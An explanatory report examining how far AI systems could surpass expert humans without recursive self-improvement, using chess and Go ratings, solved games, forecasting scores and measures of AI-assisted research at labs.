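# How far above expert humans an AI system can get without recursive self-improvement

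## What does it mean to be far above expert humans without recursive self-improvement?

Computer programs already beat every living person at some intellectual tasks. IBM's Deep Blue won a match against the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, in 2016. One of the older questions about artificial intelligence (AI) is how much further such a lead could grow, and in how many fields. The best-known answers rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of producing more capable AI systems, which then do that work better, and so on. A narrower question is how far an AI system could surpass the best human experts if people continued to design it.

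"Past the best experts" can mean better than any one of them or better than all of them working together. *After AGI*, on the blog sensemaker, relays definitions from a Google DeepMind report that treats these as very different standards. The report defines artificial general intelligence as roughly the general ability of a single human, and superintelligence as a system, or group of systems, that outperforms large, well-coordinated teams of experts in almost every domain people care about. Nearly all the hard measurements concern the lower standard, because tournaments pit programs against individuals.

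### What drops out and what stays

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) takes this classic argument as a starting point.

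Ord, a philosopher, writes the feedback as an equation. In the standard model, a system's capability A grows at a rate of k × A^r, where k is a constant and r sets how strongly present capability feeds into further progress. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, capability reaches infinity at a finite date (Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally; some limit would stop the growth first). If r is 0, the rate does not depend on A, so a better system does not speed up the development of the next one. This roughly describes a world without recursive self-improvement. Capability can still rise there, and quickly if people keep adding researchers, chips and money.

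Without recursive self-improvement, people can still make AI systems more capable in several ways. Researchers can find better designs and training methods, and companies can train bigger models with more computing power. They can use reinforcement learning, in which a system makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever scores well, so the system isn't limited to what its human examples contain. They can also let a finished model think longer about each problem, or run more copies of it. Buteau's *AGI may be a phase not the finish line* treats larger scale and new algorithms as routes to superintelligence that don't depend on self-improvement, and notes that scale also lets an owner run millions of instances at once. Nathan Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, attributes GPT-4's leap in 2023 to sheer model size, and the 2025 gains in mathematics and coding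 to longer thinking time.

In this report, recursive self-improvement means only AI systems doing AI research and engineering, so self-play counts as a training method that humans invented. Much of the evidence from games depends on this distinction. AlphaZero, the program DeepMind used to master chess and Go in 2017, learned by playing against itself, and each stronger version supplied better games for the next to learn from. This is a kind of loop, but people chose the learning rule, the network design and the chips, and all of these stayed fixed while the program improved.

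### Why the line is no longer clean

Deep Blue was clearly built without recursive self-improvement, since no AI in 1997 could have helped to build anything. The line is harder to draw for current language models, partly because people define the term differently. Ord's very broad definition covers everything from cases where humans still do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it, even if the gains soon fizzle out. By that definition, the leading laboratories are already improving their systems recursively. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, which the company says does not exist yet. Lambert's definition is stricter still, requiring a closed loop in which each round yields bigger gains than the last and friction does not cancel them out. Lambert thinks real AI development fails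 that test and expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential.

Experts who met in July 2025 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, faced much the same split. According to *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, some observers see the use of AI in AI research as a step towards full automation and rapid acceleration, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

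Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although the company says that counting lines almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. It also reports large remaining gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By then, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of an AI agent's running time) for every human workday. However, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least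 one human intervention.

The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October the agents completed, without such help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models.

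Google's account is less clear. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although some components were becoming automated with humans still involved. Google attributed the model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview on 29 November, however, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Part of the conflict may be over terminology, since the article explains the term as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, which is close to Ord's broad sense and compatible with humans in charge. It is still hard to see how a major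 factor in October's models could have produced no significant acceleration in October's measurements. The formal assessment deserves more weight than a remark in an interview, though the situation could have changed in the seven weeks between them.

All of these figures measure inputs (code, tasks, hours of agent time). They do not show how much weaker a 2026 model would be if people had built it without AI assistance, and nobody has run that experiment. Current language models are therefore mixed evidence about what human-led development can reach, because they come from organisations where people set the direction and AI did a growing part of the labour. Game engines are clearer evidence, since their makers took them past the best humans in chess and Go before any AI could write useful software. But the engines work in narrow settings with exact rules and a clear winner, so their results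 may not carry over to medicine or diplomacy.

### Speed, copying, breadth and deeper cognition

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms that a lead over human experts could take. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a mind running ten thousand times faster than a person's, which could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds organised so well that together they far outperform any existing group or individual. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a human and is vastly smarter, roughly as humans are smarter than other animals no matter how long the animals have to think.

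The first form is speed, which means doing the same thinking in less time. The second rests mainly on copying, or running many instances of one system at once. Unlike a thousand human experts, a thousand copies share the same knowledge and the same blind spots. The third form corresponds to deeper cognition, which means better judgement or better ideas per step of thought. More time or more copies of a weaker thinker would not supply this.

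Bostrom's scheme has no separate category for breadth, meaning the knowledge and skills of many fields in a single system. Breadth is closest to the collective form, because a large enough committee of specialists holds the same knowledge. But the specialists have to communicate to combine what they know. A chemist who does not know that a statistician has the missing tool will not ask for it, while one system that knows both fields may make the connection. Some results that look like deeper thought may come from this kind of breadth.

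Bostrom also argued that all three forms could eventually achieve the same things, since a superintelligence of any one form could in time develop the technology to create the other two. That argument relies on AI building better AI, so it doesn't hold without recursive self-improvement, and the form a system starts with then matters a lot. A mind of ordinary expert quality, even one that ran very fast and in many copies, might stay at that quality until people found a way to improve it.

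### Four ways to measure a gap

The simplest measure is how often the stronger side wins. Chess organisations turn results into a number with the system that Arpad Elo devised and the World Chess Federation adopted in 1970. Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, sets out how it works. A win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. If player A has a lead of D rating points over player B, then A's expected score per game is

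E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

If A's rating is 400 points higher, 10^(−400/400) is 0.1, and E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Over a hundred games, A should score about 91 points, for instance from 85 wins, 12 draws and 3 losses. The formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so adding a thousand points to every player's rating would not change any prediction.

Win rates barely distinguish between very large leads. A lead of 800 points means an expected score of 99.0%, and a lead of 1,200 means 99.9%, a difference of less than one point in a hundred games. Rating lists measure large gaps by chaining smaller ones. If A is 400 points above B, and B is 400 above C, the list places A 800 above C even if the two never meet. This relies on the formula that converts rating gaps into expected scores, which Berg checked against real games. In about 2.1 million games between strong human players,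 the underdog did somewhat better than the formula predicts. In nearly 100,000 games between chess engines of superhuman rating, the favourite did better than predicted. The formula is a decent approximation within either group, but a long chain from humans to the best engines deserves some suspicion.

Handicaps are a second measure and avoid much of this. In an odds match, the stronger side starts at a disadvantage, such as playing without a knight in chess or giving the opponent several free stones in Go. The organisers raise the handicap until the two sides score about evenly. The gap is then measured in material, and it can keep growing long after the win rate in level games has levelled off near 100%.

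Outside games, an AI system often has no opponent, but its lead can be measured by how much time or money a human would need to match its result. Anthropic reports that Claude took about two hours to trace a fault that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and estimates that a person would have needed two to three days. That ratio mostly reflects speed. The measure is more informative on tasks where extra time stops helping. Another Anthropic test involves making the training code for a small AI model run faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast, while in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast on average. The gap is one of speed if a person could match that result in a month, but not if no amount of time would be enough.

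The last measure is the share of the headroom that the machine uses. Headroom is the distance from the best human performance to the ceiling, which is the best result anyone could reach on the task with the information available. In an example from Anthropic, the problem was whether a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The scale ran from 0%, what the weak model manages alone, to 100%, what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. A team of AI agents reached 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. The humans left 77 points of headroom, and the agents gained 74 of them, or 96%. However, two people working for one week do not represent the best that humans could do, and the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

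The usual measure of accuracy for forecasts of world events is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over all questions. Lower is better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. (Some tournaments add up the errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure.) If 70% is the best probability anyone could give on the available information, a forecaster who gives it will average 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and no amount of skill will lower that. Because of this irreducible error, a superb forecaster and a merely good one can have similar scores.

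A rating gap gives the odds in one particular contest between sides that start level and follow the same rules, and does not measure power in the world. A 400-point lead would mean an expected score of 91% in both draughts and planning military campaigns, but the stakes would be very different. Outside games, rivals also start with different amounts of money, factories and soldiers. A far more skilled player can lose from a bad enough position, as large handicaps in chess demonstrate. Whether superior skill could bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete dominance over all rivals, depends on which tasks the skill covers and what its holder already controls.

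## What limits how well anyone can do a task?

An AI system can beat the best experts only by as much as they fall short of the best possible result. In noughts and crosses that margin is zero, because any careful adult can force a draw, even against a superintelligence. When people multiply twenty-digit numbers in their heads, the margin is enormous, and a cheap computer can get every answer right. Most tasks that people care about are somewhere in between. Where they fall depends partly on what limits people and partly on how good a result the task allows.

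### What holds human experts back

The brain is slow compared with electronics. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer processor runs through billions of cycles. Working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, is also very small. According to Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, people can repeat only three to seven digits backwards. Experts partly get round this by learning to see a familiar group of chess pieces or symptoms as a single unit, but that takes years of practice. Someone who played ten games of chess a day for thirty years would finish about 110,000, while AlphaZero played 44 million against itself in training.

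Evolution also shaped the brain for work other than chess or mathematics. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) compares it to a powerful gaming computer that a girl's parents have locked so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it does only a couple of operations a second, however fast the computer is. Similarly, the brain can guide a hand to a flying ball, yet most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. If people do chess and mathematics on an improvised calculator like this, even champions use a small part of the brain's capacity, and a purpose-built machine could do much better. The essay also gives a reason to doubt this explanation, which is that people differ widely in how well they drive, even though driving draws on abilities that evolution did build, such as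 recognising objects and moving around them.

Poor feedback also limits how well people perform. A chess player learns the result within hours, while a doctor who misses a diagnosis may never hear about it. *The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) reviewed 62 evaluations of how doctors' performance varied with years in practice. In 32 of them, the more experienced doctors did worse on every measure. *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) pooled 88 studies and found that practice accounted for 26% of the variation in performance in games but less than 1% in professions. This difference may be partly because a surgeon's or manager's performance is harder to measure than a chess player's, but it fits the idea that practice helps most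 where people quickly find out whether they were right.

Experts also stop improving for reasons unrelated to the task. In *Plateaus and Asymptotes* (2017), the psychologist Wayne Gray distinguishes two ways performance can level off, which look identical on a graph. A plateau is a stall below the level the person could reach, often because their method allows no further improvement, as when a two-finger typist gets no faster. An asymptote is a real limit. A better method ends a plateau, but nobody can tell beforehand whether such a method exists. High jumpers looked close to their limit until Dick Fosbury went over the bar backwards in 1968, and professional Go players improved after AlphaGo showed them new ways to play. A long run of flat results at the top of a field is therefore weak evidence that its experts have reached a real limit.

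### Is the human range narrow or wide?

The gap between ordinary and excellent performers is often large. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 study by William Shockley, in which the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero, while someone scored 100. The gap is smaller in sprinting, where the fastest runners cover 100 metres only about twice as fast as mediocre ones. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* argues that on many cognitive tasks the median practitioner is often much closer to a complete beginner than to the best in the world.

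Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about superintelligent machines, thinks this impression is parochial. In *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences, he draws a scale of intelligence with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Albert Einstein crowded near the left end and a long stretch to their right. He reasons that the two humans have the same brain structures with minor adjustments, while the chimpanzee's brain differs far more from both. If he is right, AI should pass quickly from the level of the dullest person to that of the cleverest, and should have a lot of room to improve beyond that.

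AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, compared the first of these predictions with history. Computers played chess at beginner level by 1957 but did not overtake the highest human rating until 2006 (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020). Crossing the human range took more than 30 years in Go (Grace, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020). It took between 33 and about 38 years in checkers, though the records are somewhat unreliable (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*). In StarCraft, a fast strategy video game, AI took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level (AI Impacts, 2020).

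Outside games, the record is more mixed. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) found that software took three years to go from an untrained person's accuracy at sorting photographs to a trained person's. But *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, also from AI Impacts, reports that programs that look for diabetic eye disease began just below expert level and still took about ten years to reach it.

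These times are strong evidence that AI did not cross the range of human ability quickly in the older fields, but they depend on how much effort went into the work as well as how wide the range is. A few hobbyists with slow computers will take longer to make the same progress than a company with a billion dollars. Language models went from roughly the level of an average person on technical tests in late 2022 to that of a domain expert in 2025, while their makers spent vastly more on computing than any chess programmer ever had. Either the range is narrower for general systems or spending more money gets them across it faster, and the dates alone are not enough to tell which.

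AI Impacts attributes the large differences in performance between similar human brains to harmful mutations. These keep entering the population, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people vary in how many small faults they carry. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* argues that similar brains do not imply a narrow range of performance. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but that does not mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it.

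The argument is also weakened because intelligence has no natural unit. Einstein's work fits the view that he was slightly more intelligent than other physicists and that physics rewards small differences enormously, but it equally fits the view that he was vastly more intelligent and that discoveries come in proportion to intelligence. The human range is narrow when measured by brain design but often wide when measured by results, and Yudkowsky and AI Impacts are largely measuring different things.

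Neither measurement shows how much room there is above Einstein. AI Impacts explicitly leaves that question aside, and human ability could vary widely even if the best human is just below the ceiling. Slate Star Codex speculates that if evolution opened such a large gap between humans and chimpanzees so quickly, intelligence may be like a hydrogen bomb, which is hard to invent but easy to make bigger. It adds that chess engines and self-driving cars have not followed this pattern. Evidence about the ceiling has to come from tasks where someone has computed it.

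### Games with a known ceiling

The checkers champion Marion Tinsley was very close to perfect, losing only seven games between 1950 and his death in 1995. Two of those losses were to Chinook, a program that Jonathan Schaeffer's group built at the University of Alberta, in a 1992 match that Tinsley won. They drew all six games of their 1994 rematch before Tinsley withdrew with pancreatic cancer, which gave Chinook the title.

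Schaeffer's group then set out to find the result of checkers under perfect play. The game has about 500 billion billion positions, too many to examine one by one, so the group computed the exact outcome of every position with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the opening until the relevant lines of play reached positions in that database. In 2007 the group proved that neither side can force a win, and Geller reported in Nature that the program was unbeatable (*Checkmate for checkers*, 2007).

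A perfect opponent would therefore probably have drawn nearly every game with Tinsley. By that measure, the best human had almost no room to improve. But AI Impacts points out that a guaranteed draw is not the best possible performance by every measure. Programs that never lose could still differ in how often they beat ordinary opponents, because some would be better at tempting them into mistakes. Human knowledge of the game also still had gaps. An 1800 article claimed that white could force a win from a certain position, and players argued about it for nearly two centuries until Chinook settled the matter, according to Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence*.

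Awari is a board game in which players sow stones around a set of pits and try to capture more than 24 of them. In 2002, John Romein and Henri Bal computed the best move and final result for all 889,063,398,406 positions that can occur. The work took 51 hours on 72 processors (The Register, 2002). They found that perfect play ends in a draw.

Romein and Bal used the database to check the games of the two leading programs, Marvin and Softwari, move by move. Marvin chose a correct move 82% of the time and Softwari 87%, although experts had assumed that both were almost perfect (Husna and Müller, 2025, *Analysing KataGo*). If mistakes were independent, a player with Softwari's accuracy would get through twenty moves without an error about 6% of the time (0.87^20). These percentages don't measure how serious the errors were, so some may have been minor.

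The experts' mistake is understandable. The programs beat everyone else, so no opponent could expose their errors, and the best available standard of good play was their own play. The same mistake can happen in any field where people rank experts against each other and nobody can compute the right answer. Even in chess, where engines are far stronger than people, estimates of a perfect player's rating involve a lot of guesswork.

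Husna and Müller ran a similar check on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Nobody can solve a whole game of Go on a full-size board, but an exact solver exists for certain endgame puzzles in which safe stones divide the board into small separate battles. On 22 published puzzles, KataGo's strong network with a short search found a winning move 73.6% of the time. In full matches against the solver, which began from easier positions that KataGo could win with correct play, it kept the win in 90.8% of one set and all of another. Longer searches did not reliably help. In one puzzle, KataGo found a winning move, then abandoned it as it searched further. These puzzles are unusual positions, so the results do not give KataGo's error rate in ordinary games, but they show that a program far above professional level can still fail to win positions it could have won.

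### Error that no skill can remove

In perfect-information games, all the relevant facts are on the board, so mistakes come only from the player. Forecasting is different because some of the facts do not exist yet. The Brier score of 0.21 for a perfectly known 70% event is one case of a general rule. If the true chance is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

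The term p(1 − p) is the irreducible error, and (q − p)² is the error that skill can remove. If p is 70%, a forecaster who says 60% will average 0.22 instead of 0.21. Answering 50% takes no knowledge and scores only 0.04 worse than the best possible forecast, so most of the score comes from chance, which affects every forecaster equally.

The floor can drop when new information arrives. Suppose one more fact would divide these 70% events into two groups, two-thirds of them with a 95% chance and one-third with a 20% chance. The overall average is still 70%, but a forecaster who knows the fact can expect a score of about 0.085, because the floor is 0.0475 for the first group and 0.16 for the second. Some of what looks like chance to a forecaster may therefore be missing information. If the fact was public all along, in a trade journal that nobody on the team reads, it was part of the headroom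 and a system with enough breadth could have used it, but if nobody had collected it, better thinking would not have helped.

Some fields are designed to be unpredictable, which limits how accurate any forecaster can be. In a 2010 study, Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and their co-authors found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on American football and 6% on film takings. Reeves takes this as a sign that forecasters have little skill left to gain. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep games uncertain, because nobody would watch a predictable one. Skilled forecasters improved on a flat 50% guess by 0.04 Brier points in the football data and by 0.13 on the mostly geopolitical questions of the website Metaculus, so a limit measured in football does not carry over to wars and elections.

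*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg, Kindel and colleagues, 2020) describes the largest test of this kind on individual lives, the Fragile Families Challenge. Researchers had followed 4,242 American families from a child's birth and recorded nearly 13,000 variables by age nine. The organisers asked 160 teams to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades, eviction and the child's "grit". They gave the teams the outcomes for half the families and tested their predictions on others.

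A score of 0 means a prediction was no better than guessing the average for everybody, and 1 means it was perfect. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables picked by a sociologist, so the thousands of extra variables available to the machine-learning models improved the predictions very little.

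That does not prove that children's lives are 80% chance, because the teams had only about two thousand families to learn from, too few for thirteen thousand variables, and the surveys missed much of what happened at home. Some of the organisers later interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). In it, Lundberg and colleagues separate irreducible error from learning error, which comes from having too few cases to learn from. They expect many such outcomes to stay unpredictable even with complex algorithms and large datasets. The challenge is good evidence that cleverer analysis of that dataset would have improved the predictions little, and weaker evidence about what someone could predict with different data.

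Weather forecasting is thought to have a limit of about two weeks. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in the 1960s that tiny errors in the measured state of the atmosphere grow so fast that even very good measurements extend forecasts only slightly. Vonich and Hakim tested this in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability With a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025), using GraphCast from Google DeepMind. GraphCast is a neural network, so they could work backwards from its errors to find small changes in the starting conditions that would have improved each forecast. These changes cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts retained some skill beyond thirty days.

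Nobody could have issued those forecasts, since Vonich and Hakim used the later weather to choose the starting point. Their result concerns what would be possible with far better measurements. Part of the gain also came from cancelling out GraphCast's own errors, since the same starting conditions reduced the error of a different model, Pangu-Weather, by at most 21%. *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) also found that Pangu-Weather does not reproduce the explosive early growth of very small errors that physics-based models show. A model with that flaw would make the atmosphere seem more predictable than it is. These experiments make the two-week limit less certain, but they have not overturned it.

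### Are the experts already near the limit?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the boldest claim that human experts have little room left to improve. Their thesis is that "most tasks aren't like chess". In a talk based on their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan lists three kinds of limits on human ability: computational limits (chess), intrinsic limits (writing) and limits of knowledge (medical research). Thinking faster easily overcomes computational limits, but it helps much less where the obstacle is noise, or a fact that only a long clinical trial could establish.

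They also made a testable prediction, which Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes in full. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think irreducible error is high in both areas and human performance is "essentially near that limit".

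The first half of that reasoning is sound, since elections do depend on accidents and people do resist acting against their interests. But the claim that people are already close to the limit needs separate evidence, and Awari shows how badly experts can judge this. In forecasting, according to Astral Codex Ten, most observers in 2010 would probably have placed professional superforecasters (people with a proven record among the most accurate forecasters of world events) near the limit. Since then, a team called Samotsvety has beaten ordinary superforecasters fairly consistently, though the evidence for the size of its lead comes partly from the team itself.

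Mellers, McCoy and Tetlock, in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, give another reason why algorithms have not replaced people in this field. The data are hard to quantify, and it is often unclear which past cases resemble the present one. These problems explain why older algorithms did badly, but they do not show that people forecast nearly as well as possible. A language model can read a diplomatic statement without first turning it into a number, so the difficulty of quantifying data matters less than it used to.

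Astral Codex Ten also tries to estimate the remaining headroom, using comparisons with chess and with earlier advances in forecasting. If a prediction market of strong human forecasters gave a 50% chance to an event that later happened, the best possible AI might have given it between 54% and 62%. Part of this is rough arithmetic, but it is a useful illustration of a middle position, in which there is room to improve on people but not a lot. The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* goes further and treats the forecasting and persuasion predictions as already falsified or about to be. By the summer of 2026, the best AI forecasters were about level with the best people, which does not yet refute the prediction about forecasting.

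A small gap on each task might also matter a great deal. Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* disputes an argument from computer science. Many important problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities, become so much harder as they grow that even a much more powerful mind could solve only slightly bigger ones. Critics such as the technologist Ramez Naam conclude that superhuman AI would face the same limits as people and change little.

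Branwen replies that the limit usually applies to finding the perfect answer in the worst case, which hardly anybody needs. By 2007, for example, programs had found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. An agent can also change the problem, as when somebody paints lines on a warehouse floor so that a robot with poor vision can find its way.

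Branwen then argues that small advantages accumulate. A chess engine that wins 94% of its games against the world's best player will win about 99.8% of five-game matches. (This treats the expected score as a chance of winning and ignores draws.) Small advantages also accumulate in any project that fails if one step fails. In a project with twenty steps, raising the chance of success at each step from 95% to 98% raises the whole project's chance from 36% to 67%, though the difference at any single step might reasonably seem negligible.

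This is a strong reply to Naam but only a partial one to Narayanan and Kapoor. More computing power or a clever approximation can get around a hard calculation, but neither can supply a fact that does not exist yet. If people are at the limit in forecasting elections, an AI has no advantage to accumulate there. AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, adds that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so better technical design would not remove them.

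If a small advantage does exist, though, irreducible error does not stop it from growing. Suppose a prediction market puts an event at 65% when the true chance is 70%. The market's Brier score is worse than a perfect forecaster's by only 0.05², or 0.0025. A bettor who found 500 such bets one after another, and staked a seventh of their current funds on each, would typically finish with about seventeen times their original money. But the supply of such bets is limited. Astral Codex Ten describes meeting the founder of a forecasting company whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. The founder did not expect to repeat this because the program had already taken the easy money.

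## How far have chess engines gone past the best players?

Deep Blue was only slightly stronger than the best human player. It beat Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5 in 1997, when his rating was just under 2,800. Under the Elo formula, that 58% score implies a lead of about 60 points and a performance rating of roughly 2,850, though six games are far too few for a reliable rating. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest human rating, 2,882, in 2014. Stockfish 17.1, the 2025 version of a free program that has dominated engine tournaments for years, is rated 3,644 on one of the main engine lists. Taken at face value, these ratings imply that engines have gained about 800 points since Deep Blue, and that Carlsen at his peak would score about one point in a hundred games against Stockfish.

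### Two separate rating scales

That comparison uses ratings from two groups, humans and engines, that each play almost entirely among themselves. The Elo formula uses only rating differences, so whoever runs an engine list has to choose the level its ratings start from. In xr_a_y's *CCRL scaling versus human player*, a discussion on the computer chess forum TalkChess, one contributor proposed linking the two scales through the chess machines of the 1980s and 1990s, which often entered human tournaments. But connecting those machines to Stockfish would require comparisons across many generations of engines.

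The engine lists also disagree with each other. CCRL, a group of volunteer testers, keeps several of them. In August 2026, Stockfish 18 had a rating of 3,827 on a CCRL list that uses shuffled starting positions (Banks, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (15th August)*). In February, the same program had 4,103 on the group's list for Fischer Random, another shuffled variant (*The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (28th February)*, 2026). Larry Kaufman, an American grandmaster who has worked on engines for decades, compared a CCRL list with a rival one in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*. The two agreed at around 3,500 but differed by 200 to 250 points for engines of strong amateur level, apparently because they use different statistical software.

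A point on an engine rating list may also represent a smaller difference in strength than a point on a human list. In *A direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, Laskos used a rule of thumb that counts each engine point as 0.7 of a human point, with the two scales meeting at 2,800. Stockfish 17.1 is 844 engine points above that level, or about 590 human points. Its human-scale rating would then be roughly 3,390, and its lead over Carlsen about 510 points instead of 760. Carlsen would score five points in a hundred games instead of one. The rule is about ten years old and hard to test, because people play so few serious games against modern engines without a handicap.

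Draws are another problem, because top engines draw nearly every game against each other from the normal starting position. Testers therefore use openings in which one side is well ahead, and play each opening twice with colours reversed. The Stockfish team measured a gain of up to 46 points for version 18 over version 17, and version 18 won four times as many pairs of games as it lost. The same improvement would earn far fewer points from balanced openings. A lead of 500 to 800 points over the best human is a fair estimate, but the evidence doesn't support a more exact one.

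### Playing without a piece

Odds matches avoid the conversion problem because people and programs play each other directly. Most of the recent ones involve Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built by volunteers using AlphaZero's method. Its odds bots play on the website Lichess and start without a knight, a rook or a queen. Much of the record comes from Kaufman, who is not a neutral source because he runs the bots, on computers at home, but anyone can look up the games.

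In May 2025, Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, played 16 games against the knight-odds bot. Each side had three minutes plus two seconds per move (3+2). Nakamura won the first game, drew two and lost 13, so the bot won 14–2 (Kaufman 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). He chatted to viewers throughout, and Kaufman thought he could have done somewhat better with less talk and some preparation.

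Nakamura still did much better than his peers. Before his match, players from the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version and won none. Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, had lost 8.5–0.5 to the knight-odds bot at 3+2 in January, according to a post in Blass (2025), *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. Under the Elo formula, 4% is the expected score of a player about 550 points weaker. Without a knight, the bot was beating elite grandmasters about as heavily as Carlsen at his peak would beat someone rated 2,330.

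Nakamura then played the rook-odds bot, again at 3+2, and lost 9.5–4.5, with two wins and five draws in 14 games. He moved first in eight of the games, a small extra advantage. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, wrote that Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference. The bot had faster hardware by then, though Kaufman thought that helped only modestly.

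Nakamura had also drawn a match against the queen-odds bot at bullet chess, in which each player typically has about a minute for the whole game. That result may mean little, since Kaufman, in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, counted only five bullet games between them. In a larger sample of one-minute games against players with Lichess bullet ratings above 3,000 (these run far above official ratings), the bot won 338, drew 50 and lost 58, a score of 81%.

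### What more thinking time changes

Very fast games exaggerate the gap. Christopher Whittington, who has written chess programs since 1980, complained that players make too many simple oversights in blitz and bullet for the results to prove anything. Kaufman replied that a bot's performance at long time controls should be several hundred points lower than in blitz (Whittington, 2026, *Queen for Knight challenge*).

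In December 2024, the bot played a match against the American grandmaster Awonder Liang at several time limits. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), from Leela Chess Zero, reports that the bot won with six wins, seven draws and one loss. Liang scored only 2 points in the ten games with three minutes a side plus two seconds per move. In the other four games, with eight or ten minutes a side plus a few seconds per move, he scored 2.5 and didn't lose.

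Joel Benjamin, a former US champion who had helped IBM prepare Deep Blue, played the first knight-odds match at a classical time control in January 2025. He had 60 minutes per game plus 30 seconds per move. His rating was 2,473, about 400 points below Carlsen's peak. He beat the bot 4.5–3.5, with two wins, one loss and five draws.

The organisers limited the bot to 20,000 positions per move, or about one second of computing time. Benjamin won the first two games under that limit. After the third game, the organisers raised it to 30,000, and the bot won one and drew four of the remaining five games. Kaufman said the better results could easily be a coincidence.

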